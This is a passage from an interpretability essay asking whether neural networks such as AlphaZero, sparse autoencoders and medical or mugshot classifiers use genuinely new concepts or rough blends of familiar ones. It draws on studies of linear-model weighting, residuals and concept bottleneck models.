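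The guarantee is also limited to the existence of a translation. It doesn't cover how long the translation is or whether anyone can use it. If Bob's latent is a complete record of the first metal sample, for example, it determines the density, but Bob may never have thought of dividing mass by volume.

The theorem also does not settle the case of the rectangle. Two exact scale drawings of one rectangle each reveal its height and width, so that pair is a natural latent. But area and aspect ratio are also a natural latent, because each pair can be calculated from the other. The theorem identifies the information that the drawings share, but not how to divide it into concepts.

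Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, get a stronger result from stronger assumptions. They assume that hidden concepts generate the data and that each item belongs to a known class, such as sharks or turtles. Each class is linked to some of the concepts. Both animals are linked to "ocean", for instance, but only turtles are linked to "shell". If the links differ enough between classes, a model that matches the data with no more links than necessary can recover each concept separately. It may get the order of the concepts wrong or stretch the scale of each one, but it can't mix them together.

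Imagine a workshop that makes rectangles using two dials. One dial changes only the height and the other changes only the width. A description in terms of height and width needs two links between dials and concepts, but area and aspect ratio need four, because each dial affects both. If one dial enlarged the rectangle without changing its shape, and the other changed its shape without changing its area, the count would be reversed. (The dials only illustrate the idea, since the proof sets aside purely linear cases like this one.)

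I think this is the best reply to the sceptics, because it makes the choice of vocabulary depend on how things in the world vary. But Zheng and colleagues assume that a true list of concepts lies behind the data, and a sceptic can reject that assumption.

### Basic features in neural networks

If a network came with an obvious list of basic features, we could at least say what counts as a blend *for that network*. Some researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder would find such a list once its dictionary was large enough. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, it is complete, and its features don't divide into smaller ones.

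They first compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, and two dictionaries for another language model, Gemma 2 2B. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reproduced the activations more accurately. Some features improved its accuracy, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. For example, GPT-2's 1,536-entry dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-entry one had nothing close to it. Other features overlapped with entries already in the smaller dictionary, sometimes with several of them.

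Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves. It rewrote each of the 49,152 features in a large dictionary as a sum of about four ingredients on average, drawn from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into ingredients for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby included ingredients for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. Given only descriptions of the ingredients, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The ingredients also resembled the entries in smaller dictionaries.

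So the same item can be one entry in a large dictionary and a blend of several in a small one. This doesn't show that the ingredients are more basic. The recipes account for only about 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something that its ingredients leave out. Entries in a small dictionary can also be broken down into entries from a large one. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary for it could have six entries, such as "blue" and "square", while a large one could have nine, such as "blue square". A blue square is then a combination of two entries in the small dictionary, and a blue thing is any one of three entries in the large one, "blue square", "blue circle" or "blue triangle".

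The evidence helps the sceptics, but only to a limited extent. It comes from one method and two fairly small models, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They attribute the composite features to the training penalty that encourages the autoencoder to use few entries at a time. A better method might still find a privileged list. Until one does, having a single entry in an autoencoder is poor evidence that something is a single concept.

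### What the sceptic must grant

The original dispute was about what people lack, so the relevant starting vocabulary is theirs. Chess players, for example, count material but have never heard of poise. Once somebody writes down the human vocabulary, it is a matter of fact whether a candidate concept can be defined in it, and whether practised players can achieve the same results without the concept. A different species would have a different vocabulary, but that doesn't make these facts arbitrary, just as the existence of other languages doesn't make it arbitrary which words English lacks.

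The sceptic must also accept that some answers stay the same when the basic terms change. Poise can replace material as a basic term, and material can replace poise, because each can be recovered from the other, given space and king exposure. Two positions that agree on poise, space and king exposure must also agree on material, so the swap neither creates nor removes a Padoa pair. "White can give checkmate on this move" can't replace material, because nobody can recover the material count from space, king exposure and whether there is a mate. It also has a Padoa pair whether the list includes material or poise. The sceptical argument shows that calling a pure blend a mere mixture is arbitrary, but it doesn't apply to concepts that draw new distinctions.

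How much to put on the human list remains an open question, because a very short list makes familiar ideas count as new and a list of every piece placement leaves nothing new. Researchers can deal with this by publishing the list, and saying whose vocabulary it is, before they test a candidate. Any new distinction they then find is new relative to that list and to every other list that people can translate into it and back.

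## Whether the exact weights matter

A pure blend such as poise draws no new distinction, so whether it counts as a concept depends on which of the four views one holds. The answer matters less if rough weights work as well as exact ones, because people could then describe the blend in a few words and use it at the board, and little about it would be new. If only the exact weights work, knowing the familiar concepts in it helps people much less.

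### Equal and random weights

Rough weights often do very well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. Each compared human judges' predictions with weighted sums of the same 3 to 11 measurements. One task, for example, was to predict students' grades from test scores and personality ratings.

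They first *standardised* the measurements, giving each the same average and the same spread. For the random weights, they chose only the sign of each weight in advance, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour, and drew 10,000 sets of sizes at random. They also fitted a weighted sum to the judges' predictions, which approximates the judges' weights but applies them the same way every time. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

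| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best weights for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings in Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
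| Value of an ellipse | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row, and equal weights did better still. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the three products. No weighted sum of the three features can reproduce those values exactly, but a plain sum still correlated .97 with them.

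These figures help separate weighing concepts better from applying them better, which the better-use account treats together. The model of the Illinois judges used their own weights and scored .50 to their .33, while random weights scored .51. The judges' weights were no worse than random ones, so they seem to have lost mainly by applying them inconsistently. If chess is similar, a program could gain a lot by applying familiar concepts the same way every time and very little by weighing them exactly. But Dawes thought that chess skill lay in how a grandmaster codes the board so as to see the right moves, which is closer to the new-concepts account.

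The three rows in which equal weights beat regression are weaker evidence than they look, because regression has to estimate its weights from data. Dawes says it needs 15 to 20 cases per measurement before its weights do better on new cases than equal ones, and the Illinois sample had nine per measurement. A program that learns from millions of games doesn't have this problem. With 861 psychiatric patients and 11 measurements, regression did just as well on new cases as on those used to estimate its weights, and it accounted for 21% of the variation in diagnoses, compared with only 12% for equal weights.

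### The flat maximum and its conditions

Psychologists call this pattern a *flat maximum*. If we plot accuracy against the choice of weights, accuracy changes little near its peak, so weights that differ somewhat from the best ones do almost as well.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much accuracy is lost by using weights other than the best ones. If the best weight for a single standardised measurement is 0.9, using 0.8 instead loses the square of the difference, or 1% of the variation in the outcome. With several independent measurements, these losses add up. If the best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and we replace them all with 0.5, the average loss is 1/48, or about 2%, per measurement. (Wainer printed 1/96 because he left out a division by the width of the interval.) With three measurements, the best weights would account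 for about 81% of the variation on average, and equal weights would account for about 6 percentage points less.

Wainer's conditions are that we know the direction of each measurement and that the measurements are positively correlated. The correlations matter a great deal, as we can see by comparing the blends X + 2Y and 2X + Y, where X and Y are standardised concepts.

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two blends |
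|---|---|
| .5 | .93 |
| 0 | .80 |
| −.5 | .50 |
| −.9 | −.36 |

Which concept gets the double weight hardly matters in the top row, but in the bottom row the two blends tend to rank cases in opposite orders.

McClelland (1978) argues in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that desirable qualities are normally negatively correlated when people have to choose. Nobody needs weights to choose an option that is best in every respect. Once we remove every option that another equals or beats on all counts, any remaining option that is better than another in one respect is worse in some other respect. McClelland estimated that two desirable qualities typically correlate between −.7 and −1 among the remaining options. At −.93, equal weights capture only 12.4% of the variation in the judgements of someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. At that correlation, if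 one of the true weights is above 0.58, ignoring the other quality entirely is better than weighting the two equally.

The moves a strong player hesitates between are probably like this. Winning the pawn and gaining space each give something up, so a modest change of weights in the invented rule switched the decision. Rough weights could therefore rank all legal moves quite well and still lead to a bad choice among the best few.

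Both sides cite the Denver police department's choice of ammunition. Policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give stopping an attacker relative to avoiding injuries, so two researchers suggested equal weights, which led to a bullet that was better than the standard one on both counts. Dawes presents this as a success. He also notes that all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both counts, and that any weights would have led to one of those eight. The choice among those eight still depended on the weights. McClelland reports that the two qualities had a correlation of −.98. By his formula, equally weighted scores would then capture about 4% of the variation in scores weighted 0.75 and 0.25.

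### Scores with small whole numbers

Doctors use blends with rough weights every day. The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and two points for a previous stroke. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) points out that the name contains almost the whole scoring rule.

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, tested how much such rounding worsens predictions on 22 public data sets, two of them from chess endgames. They chose up to ten features, fitted weights, and rounded these to whole numbers between −3 and 3. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Rounding lowered the AUC by less than 0.01 on average. Five features with rounded weights did about as well as a weighted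 sum of all the features (38 on average), with an AUC of 0.87. A random forest, which can combine features in non-additive ways, reached 0.92. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from combinations that no weighted sum can express, rather than from more exact weights.

Jung and colleagues treat rounding as random noise in the total. By their formula, an AUC of 0.90 falls only to 0.89 if the noise variance is a tenth of the variance in scores within each group, and to 0.82 if the two variances are equal.

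The loss also depends on how one rounds. Liu and colleagues give the example of weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding these directly gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which discards half the features. Multiplying them by about 3.45 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, which keeps their proportions much better. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) compares rounding with a direct search for the best whole-number weights. In one task, predicting from four questions whether someone earns more than $50,000, the only weights allowed were at first −1, 0 and 1. Rounding reached an AUC of 0.792 and the direct search 0.846, though the rounded result varied a lot between runs. With weights up to 2, both reached 0.849. So a large loss after rounding may only be due to the rounding method, and a search might find rough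 weights that perform better.

### When a small error ruins the blend

Suppose two familiar concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.141) in a network's activation space, only about 8 degrees apart. A program acts on the direction (0, 1), which is about −7.02 times the first concept plus 7.09 times the second. The first coordinates cancel because 7.09 × 0.99 is about 7.02, and the second coordinate is 7.09 × 0.141, or about 1.

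| Weights | Resulting direction | Angle from the target |
|---|---|---|
| −7.02; 7.09 | (0, 1) | 0° |
| −7.02; 7.80 | (0.70, 1.10) | about 32.5° |
| 1; 1 | (1.99, 0.141) | about 86° |
| −1; 1 | (−0.01, 0.141) | about 4° |

Raising the second weight by 10% turns the result by about 32.5 degrees. The same change turns the equal-weight sum by only about 0.2 degrees.

The large weights cancel almost everything the two concepts share and magnify the small difference between them. Two positions that differ only by 1 along the target have the same score on the first concept and differ by only 0.141 on the second. If a player misjudges each concept score by about 0.1, independently, the error in the total is about 1, as large as the difference the player is looking for. In the equal-weight sum, the error would be about 0.14.

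The target has an explicit definition in terms of the two familiar concepts, so like any pure blend, it has no Padoa pair. In practice, though, positions that look the same to a player on both concepts can differ a lot on the target, so the blend behaves much like a new distinction.

The methods behind the flat maximum fail here. The first concept does not help predict the target by itself, but it needs a large negative weight because it removes the irrelevant part of the second. Statisticians call this *suppression*, and Wainer advised investigating it when negative weights persist after all the measurements have been scored in the right direction.

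Dawes mentions a real case that may be similar. Forty-three loan officers tried to tell which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios, and were right about 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time on its own. On a logarithmic scale, this ratio is assets minus liabilities, and both tend to grow with the size of the firm. If we gave liabilities a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, a firm 100 times as large as another with the same ratio would appear to have a ratio almost 60% higher. The recipe is very short, but it leaves little room for error. (Density is another such case.)

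### Testing a blend by changing its weights

These results suggest a test for any blend found in a network. Researchers would replace its weights with the best rough ones they can find and measure how much worse the predictions or moves become. If they become only slightly worse, people can get nearly all the benefit of the blend without the exact weights.

However, rounding the weights can fail to show that a blend is fragile. The weights −7.02 and 7.09 round to −7 and 7, which leaves the result only 4 degrees from the target. Researchers therefore also need to change each weight separately, as in the 10% example.

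The outcome of rounding can depend on the units alone. Suppose the second concept is recorded on a scale that makes its scores 1.4 times as large, so its weight drops to 5.07. If we shrink the weights to fit between −3 and 3 and round them, we get −3 and 2. The result is 30 degrees from the target, although neither the concepts nor the program has changed. Standardising the scores first removes the arbitrary choice of units, but makes the result depend on the sample of positions.

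The effect of an error in the weights also depends on how positions vary in the sample. With the second weight 10% too high, the blend still correlates .84 with the target if positions vary equally and independently along the two axes. If they vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, the correlation drops to .16. If they don't vary along the first axis at all, the error doesn't lower the correlation. A blend that passes the test on ordinary positions can therefore fail on unusual ones.

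Correlated concepts also make it hard to say which weights are the real ones. Liu and colleagues produced two scores for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. One used the lesion's oval shape, and the other replaced this with a point if the patient was at least 45. On new cases, their AUCs were 0.853 and 0.859. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) studies collections of such nearly equivalent scoring systems. So when a rough recipe works, it shows that people could do the task that way, but not that the network does.

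Finally, researchers have to choose what kind of loss to measure. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, warn that rounding can spoil a score's *calibration*, the match between the risks it predicts and how often the event happens. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) presents a method for choosing whole-number weights by the benefit of the resulting decisions. For chess, the natural measure is the quality of the moves, and programmers have long tuned their weights to improve it.

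### What each view makes of the result

Defenders of the first view can say that the test is irrelevant, because −7.02 and 7.09 define the target just as well as equal weights define a plain sum. But they have to decide whether a familiar concept is an exact quantity or only as much of it as people can judge. If players can't tell apart scores that differ by 0.141, then a list of the scores as players judge them allows Padoa pairs for the target, which makes the target new relative to that list even by the first view's own standard.

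On the second view, there is less reason to name a blend that still works when its weights are rounded, because rounding shortens its recipe. But a blend that depends on exact weights can also have a short recipe. "Assets divided by liabilities" is fragile in this way and takes only four words, so counting bits would not pick it out as unusual.

The difference matters most on the third view. Doctors can apply a blend like CHADS₂ with the concepts they already have, although according to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), whole-number weights alone don't make a score practical. With near-cancelling weights, a player can memorize the recipe and still get nothing useful from it, because errors in judging the ingredients grow about tenfold. A player who learned to see the total directly would avoid those errors, much as someone can learn whether a block's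 density is above 1 by dropping it in water, without weighing or measuring it. On the third view, blends with near-cancelling weights have the best claim among pure blends to be new concepts.

A sceptic who holds the fourth view will point out that the fragility depends on which concepts one starts with. For someone whose basic concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target is one of the basic concepts, and the second familiar concept is a mixture that isn't fragile, with weights of 0.99 and 0.141. But these players start with the two nearly parallel concepts, and an experiment can measure how accurately they can judge each one.

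## What remains after the best combination of known features

Changing the weights of a blend shows how much its exact numbers matter, but not whether the program also uses something outside the blend. To check for that, researchers can predict the program's verdicts from the familiar concepts and examine what the predictions miss.

### Three predictions of the same outcome

The test compares three predictions for the same cases. The first is a weighted sum of the familiar concept scores. The second can be any function of those scores, however complicated. The third uses the raw input, such as the full chess position or every pixel of a photograph. If some function of the scores predicts better than the weighted sum, the familiar concepts interact. If the raw input allows a better prediction than any function of the scores, the difference is the *residual*, the part of the prediction that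 the best combination of familiar concepts doesn't account for.

Suppose a program subtracts two pawns from White's score when White's king is both exposed and cramped, and adds one pawn when the position has some feature F that players have never listed. Half of all positions have an exposed king, half have a cramped king and half have F, and the three are independent.

| White's king | Verdict without F | Verdict with F | Best prediction from the two concepts | Best weighted sum |
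|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposed nor cramped | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Exposed or cramped, not both | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Exposed and cramped | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

The weighted sum starts at 1 and subtracts 1 for exposure and 1 for cramping. It accounts for 50% of the variation in the verdicts (their average squared distance from the mean). The best function of the two concepts predicts the average verdict in each row and accounts for 75%, so the interaction between them adds 25 percentage points. The raw position fully determines the verdict, so the residual 25% depends on details of the position that the two concepts don't capture.

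The best function of the scores predicts the average outcome among cases with the same scores, so any residual comes from cases that agree on every listed concept and still differ in a predictable way. The test is therefore a statistical form of Padoa's method, and a pure blend of the listed concepts, such as poise, leaves no residual.

Researchers can't try every function of the concept scores, so they train a flexible model on them. They overestimate the residual if this model misses a good function, and underestimate it if their model of the raw input is weak. They also have to test all the models on new cases, because a flexible model can memorise the ones it was trained on.

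### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Experts cannot see a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina, according to *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023). But in 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a neural network that detected it with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Eye doctors proposed explanations ranging from the geometry of the blood vessels to traces of mascara.

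Yamashita and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tried to do the task with features that doctors already measure. They photographed one eye from each of 76 men and 36 women and recorded features such as the colour around the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the disc's shape and the angles of the blood vessels. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these measurements into a probability, and tested it on each eye after fitting it to the other 111.

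Their abstract reports a "discrimination accuracy rate" of 77.9%. This can't be the share of eyes classified correctly, because 87 of 112 eyes would be 77.7% and 88 would be 78.6%. A later paper by the same group, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, calls it an AUC, which fits.

The 0.19 difference between 0.97 and 0.78 is an unreliable estimate of the residual. With so few eyes, chance alone could put the regression's AUC anywhere from roughly 0.68 to 0.88. The regression also had little data to learn from. Delavari and colleagues tested about 40 measurements, and by Dawes's rule of thumb, regression would need 600 to 800 eyes before its weights were likely to beat equal ones. They also did not correct for the false positives that so many tests produce. Poplin's network learned from far larger collections, the UK Biobank and an American screening service.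 Another network, which used only the UK Biobank, reached 0.93.

The people photographed also matter. The volunteers were healthy and 25.8 years old on average. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained deep networks on data from a mixed population of hospital patients, including 135,667 photographs of this kind, and reached an AUC of only 0.80. That is 0.17 below Poplin's network, a gap almost as large as the supposed residual. If Munk's network were the benchmark, the residual would be 0.02.

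Even on identical photographs, the subtraction would not isolate what the known features cannot explain. Yamashita and colleagues fitted only weighted sums of those features, so part of any shortfall could come from interactions between them.

Using more eyes and more features has helped only a little. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used 42 features of 1,653 eyes. They cite 80.4% for this method in people over 40 and 63.2% in children with an average age of 8.5. They compare the 80.4% with 97% for deep networks and accept that their features may not fully capture the differences between the sexes.

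Of the 42 features, 36 are colour readings, four at each of nine places in the photograph. The four are the amounts of red, green and blue, and red divided by the sum of all three. This ratio can be calculated from the other three readings, but not as a weighted sum of them. Listing it as a feature therefore lets the regression use one interaction, much as the column for "exposure while cramped" did in the chess example. How much of a success counts as weighting rather than interaction depends on which features researchers list. The residual does not change, because a combination that can use any function of the colours could already include the ratio.

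### Using the network to look for the missing feature

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to the first of these studies in a letter with the same title. They trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, reached 82.9% accuracy and used it to test explanations. One was that the network recognises a patchwork in the retina, which might arise because women's cells switch off one of their two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and would lack this patchwork, but the network classified 33 of 36 such patients as female, so Dieck and colleagues dropped the idea.

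They also covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares to see where this changed the network's answer most. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of cases. After looking through hundreds of photographs, they settled on the angles between blood vessels there, a feature Yamashita and colleagues had already measured.

They then taught people to use it in an online quiz, where they explained the visible differences, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and tested people on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, and the best reached about 70%. Dieck and colleagues suggest that the network uses further features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us". That may be true, but the quiz can't establish it. People judged the angles by eye, so the shortfall includes their errors in measuring a feature they knew about, and they may also have combined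 the cues badly. Better training may help too, since ophthalmologists who started at chance level have since improved significantly after learning new retinal features for this task.

Delavari and colleagues took more care to avoid false positives. They trained a neural network and used maps of the image regions that influenced it to draw up a long list of possible differences. They then shortlisted these on 100 new photographs and tested the shortlist on another 400. Five differences were confirmed. In men, for example, the area around the optic disc was darker and the blood vessels had more branches. Each difference was small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If the five were independent, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.65. The real figure is probably lower because they overlap heavily: an eye with more branches tends to have more junctions and a greater total length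 of vessel.

Any eye doctor can understand the idea of "more branches." The retinal studies have found new facts about familiar features like this one, but they have not yet used a shared set of photographs to measure what remains after those features are accounted for.

### Judges and defendants' faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, ran the comparison on a single set of cases. They studied how judges in one North Carolina county decide whether to jail defendants before trial, and trained a network to predict the decision from the pixels of the mug shot alone. (It predicts what the judge does, which is not evidence about what the defendant will do.)

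Their list of known features included sex, age, race and skin tone, along with ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked. They also included ordinary people's guesses about whom the judge would jail, which can reflect things that people recognise but can't articulate. The whole list accounted for 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone accounted for 19.5%.

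Some of the other 77.7% is error in the network's predictions rather than discovery, so Ludwig and Mullainathan tested how well each source of information predicts the judges' real decisions.

| Information used | Variation explained in the network's predictions | Variation explained in judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Known features, without people's guesses | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| Known features, guesses and two newly named features | 27.3% | 2.2% |
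| The network's prediction | – | 3.3% |
| All of these | – | 3.9% |

The figures in the last column are small because faces are weak predictors of any single decision. The known features account for less than a quarter of the network's output, but they predict about half as much of the judges' behaviour as the network does. Anyone who reports a residual should therefore say whether it is in the program's predictions or in the outcome the program is supposed to predict. The table uses weighted sums, but Ludwig and Mullainathan found similar results with more flexible models of the link between the network's predictions and the known features, so interactions among those features are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

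### How a residual got a name

To find out what the network had picked up, they used a second network that generates realistic mug shots. They took an artificial face and changed it step by step in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail, while keeping it believable. In one pair of faces made this way, the predicted chance was 13% for one face and 41% for the other. Real faces differ in many irrelevant ways, and this procedure removes most of those differences.

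Fifty-four people each saw 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face in each pair the network rated more likely to go to jail, and were told the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what the difference was, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mug shots for grooming. These ratings accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the description did capture something in the network.

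Ludwig and Mullainathan also repeated the procedure on what was left. They matched jailed and released defendants on grooming and skin tone, trained a new predictor on the matched pairs and generated new faces. This time about 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was. On its own, this feature accounted for 3.8% of the variation in the original network's predictions. Adding grooming and facial fullness to the full list of known features raised the share explained from 22.3% to 27.3%.

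"Well-groomed" is a familiar concept. The participants came up with it after a few dozen examples, and the raters did not have to be taught what it meant. But people didn't know that it is associated with judges' decisions. Fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, asked how judges decide, mentioned nothing about a defendant's appearance except race. "Heavy-faced" is a slightly less clear case because it covers words such as "wide", "puffy" and "round", but all of them are familiar too. On the first view, both findings add new propositions about judges but no new concepts.

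This result can't be extended to the other 73% of the network's predictions. The procedure ends by asking people to put a difference into words, so a distinction that nobody could name would stay in the residual however often the procedure ran. The generated faces also can't show a feature that the second network never learned to draw.

On 360 guesses about real mug shots, the fifteen practitioners predicted the judges' decisions as well as the network did. Their guesses and the network's predictions each accounted for about 1.7% of the variation, and together they accounted for 3.4%, almost exactly the sum. The sample is small, but this suggests that the practitioners and the network were responding to largely different things. The practitioners' guesses also drew on more than the features they listed, so people can evidently have a residual of their own.

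### Networks that must use named concepts

Engineers can build part of the test into a network by using a *concept bottleneck model*, which has two stages. The first turns the raw input into scores for named concepts, such as "exposed king" and "cramped king", and the second predicts the outcome from those scores alone. If the model does as well as an unrestricted network, the named concepts seem to be enough.

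A *completeness score* measures how much of the full network's improvement over guessing the concepts can recover. It divides the concepts' improvement by the full network's. If guessing is right 50% of the time, predictions from the concepts 80% and predictions from the full network 90%, the score is 30/40, or 75%.

Some designs add a *residual channel*, a second path from the raw input that bypasses the named concepts. This can make the model more accurate, but how much the channel contributes is a poor measure of the residual. In the invented chess program, the channel could carry exposure and cramping as well as F, and the named concepts would then seem to contribute nothing. To prevent this, researchers can fit the concepts first and let the channel predict only what they leave unexplained. In the chess example, the channel would then account for the correct 25% of the variation.

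The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Most of these models use soft scores, such as 0.8 for "probably cramped", and a soft score can carry information unrelated to its label. Suppose the first stage gives the following scores for "cramped".

| Position | Score without F | Score with F |
|---|---|---|
| Not cramped | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cramped | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the scores are right every time. But the second stage can also detect F from the score, because 0.2 and 0.9 occur only when F is present. The model therefore predicts every verdict correctly, with a completeness score of 100% and no residual, even though F is not on the list. Researchers call this *leakage*.

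Rounding each score to yes or no removes the leak here, but it also discards legitimate information about how cramped the king is, which may then turn up in the residual. It is safer to take the concept scores from a source other than the network under test. For example, Yamashita and colleagues measured angles and colours in the photographs, and Ludwig and Mullainathan paid strangers to rate faces.

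Even without leakage, a long list of concepts can predict well when the concepts are irrelevant. A quick way to score an image for thousands of concepts is to use a model that represents pictures and words as points in one space, and to measure how far the picture lies along each word's direction. If the space has 512 dimensions, any 512 words with independent directions span it, so "carburettor", "Tuesday" and 510 other irrelevant words would predict a bird's species as well as 512 words about beaks and feathers. A shorter list can't span the space, but 256 random directions still capture half of a random direction's squared length on average.

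A high completeness score means little until researchers compare it with the score for an equally long list of arbitrary words. If 100 meaningful words reach 85% and 100 arbitrary ones reach 82%, the meanings add only three percentage points. Researchers should also compare the 36 colour readings of the retina with readings from places in the photograph that no doctor would choose.

### What a residual can mean

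A mundane explanation for the residual is measurement error. When a concept score is noisy, the raw input often contains a cleaner version of the same concept, and a network that uses it will appear to use a new concept. Better measurement shrinks this kind of residual without adding a concept. For example, two people's ratings of how well-groomed the same face looked had a correlation of only .14. Ludwig and Mullainathan averaged about 11 ratings per photograph for the test cases, which makes the score roughly 64% signal if the raters' errors are independent. With perfect ratings, grooming might account for 3.9% of the variation in the network's predictions instead of 2.5%.

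A residual can also come from a familiar concept that nobody put on the list. Grooming was missing until 54 people named it, and the mascara that eye doctors joked about would have been another such concept. Researchers can find these concepts by matching cases on everything listed and asking experts who know the field's full vocabulary what still differs. This explanation is more likely when the list is shorter.

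Only a residual that survives both checks is a candidate for a new distinction. The case for it would be stronger if people could learn to recognise it from examples but still couldn't describe it. Neither the retinal studies nor the study of judges has shown this. Their residuals are compatible with new concepts, but the parts researchers have identified so far are familiar features: vessels, colours, tidy hair and round faces.

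## Chess engines: new concepts or familiar ones weighed differently

Chess programs could beat every human player before any program learned the game from scratch. Stockfish 8 evaluated positions with twelve main sub-functions, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. McGrath and colleagues explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that many of these give separate scores for White and Black and for the middlegame and endgame. The program subtracts Black's score from White's and adjusts the result to the phase of the game. Its evaluation is therefore slightly more complex than a fixed weighted sum, but people wrote every concept into it.

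Schut and colleagues attribute the superhuman strength of earlier chess engines to computing power, because these engines examine vastly more continuations than a person can. So superhuman play doesn't require new concepts. AlphaZero could still have new concepts, since it beat the earlier engines while examining far fewer positions.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers reported that replacing its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network gained about 90 points on the Elo chess rating scale in their test matches. (A player rated 90 points higher should score about 63%.) They had trained the network on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions. The network could have gained strength by learning a shortcut for looking a few moves ahead with the old evaluation's concepts, by combining those concepts in non-additive ways, or by drawing new distinctions. The match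 results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Familiar concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero has no sub-functions to inspect, so McGrath and colleagues used *linear probes*. A probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights chosen so that the sum predicts a concept's value. They built probes for Stockfish 8's sub-functions and for 116 narrower concepts, such as forks, pins and contested files. They fitted each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. Many concepts were easier to predict from the trained network than from the raw position or an untrained network.

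A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the later journal article, reports some evidence of use. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a known strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme.

Even the best probes were imperfect. For most concepts, accuracy rose through the first half of the network's 20 blocks and then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their list of concepts covers only the earlier layers. They also split the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Unfamiliar concepts or weighted totals of familiar ones could explain these results, as well as the falling accuracy that Lomasov and colleagues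 found in a different chess network.

Some of the probes' errors had an ordinary explanation. One probe predicted Stockfish 8's total score, and its largest errors included 12 positions where it was too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, while AlphaZero's network apparently has to encode some lookahead. These errors therefore probably reflected the familiar idea that Black is about to lose the queen, rather than an alien judgement.

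McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations of positions from familiar concepts. Using only piece counts, they got piece values close to the conventional ones. When they used six of Stockfish 8's concepts, material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps, and king safety, mobility and threats only after 8,000. These weights show which concepts correlate with AlphaZero's evaluations, but not how much of the evaluations the concepts fail to explain.

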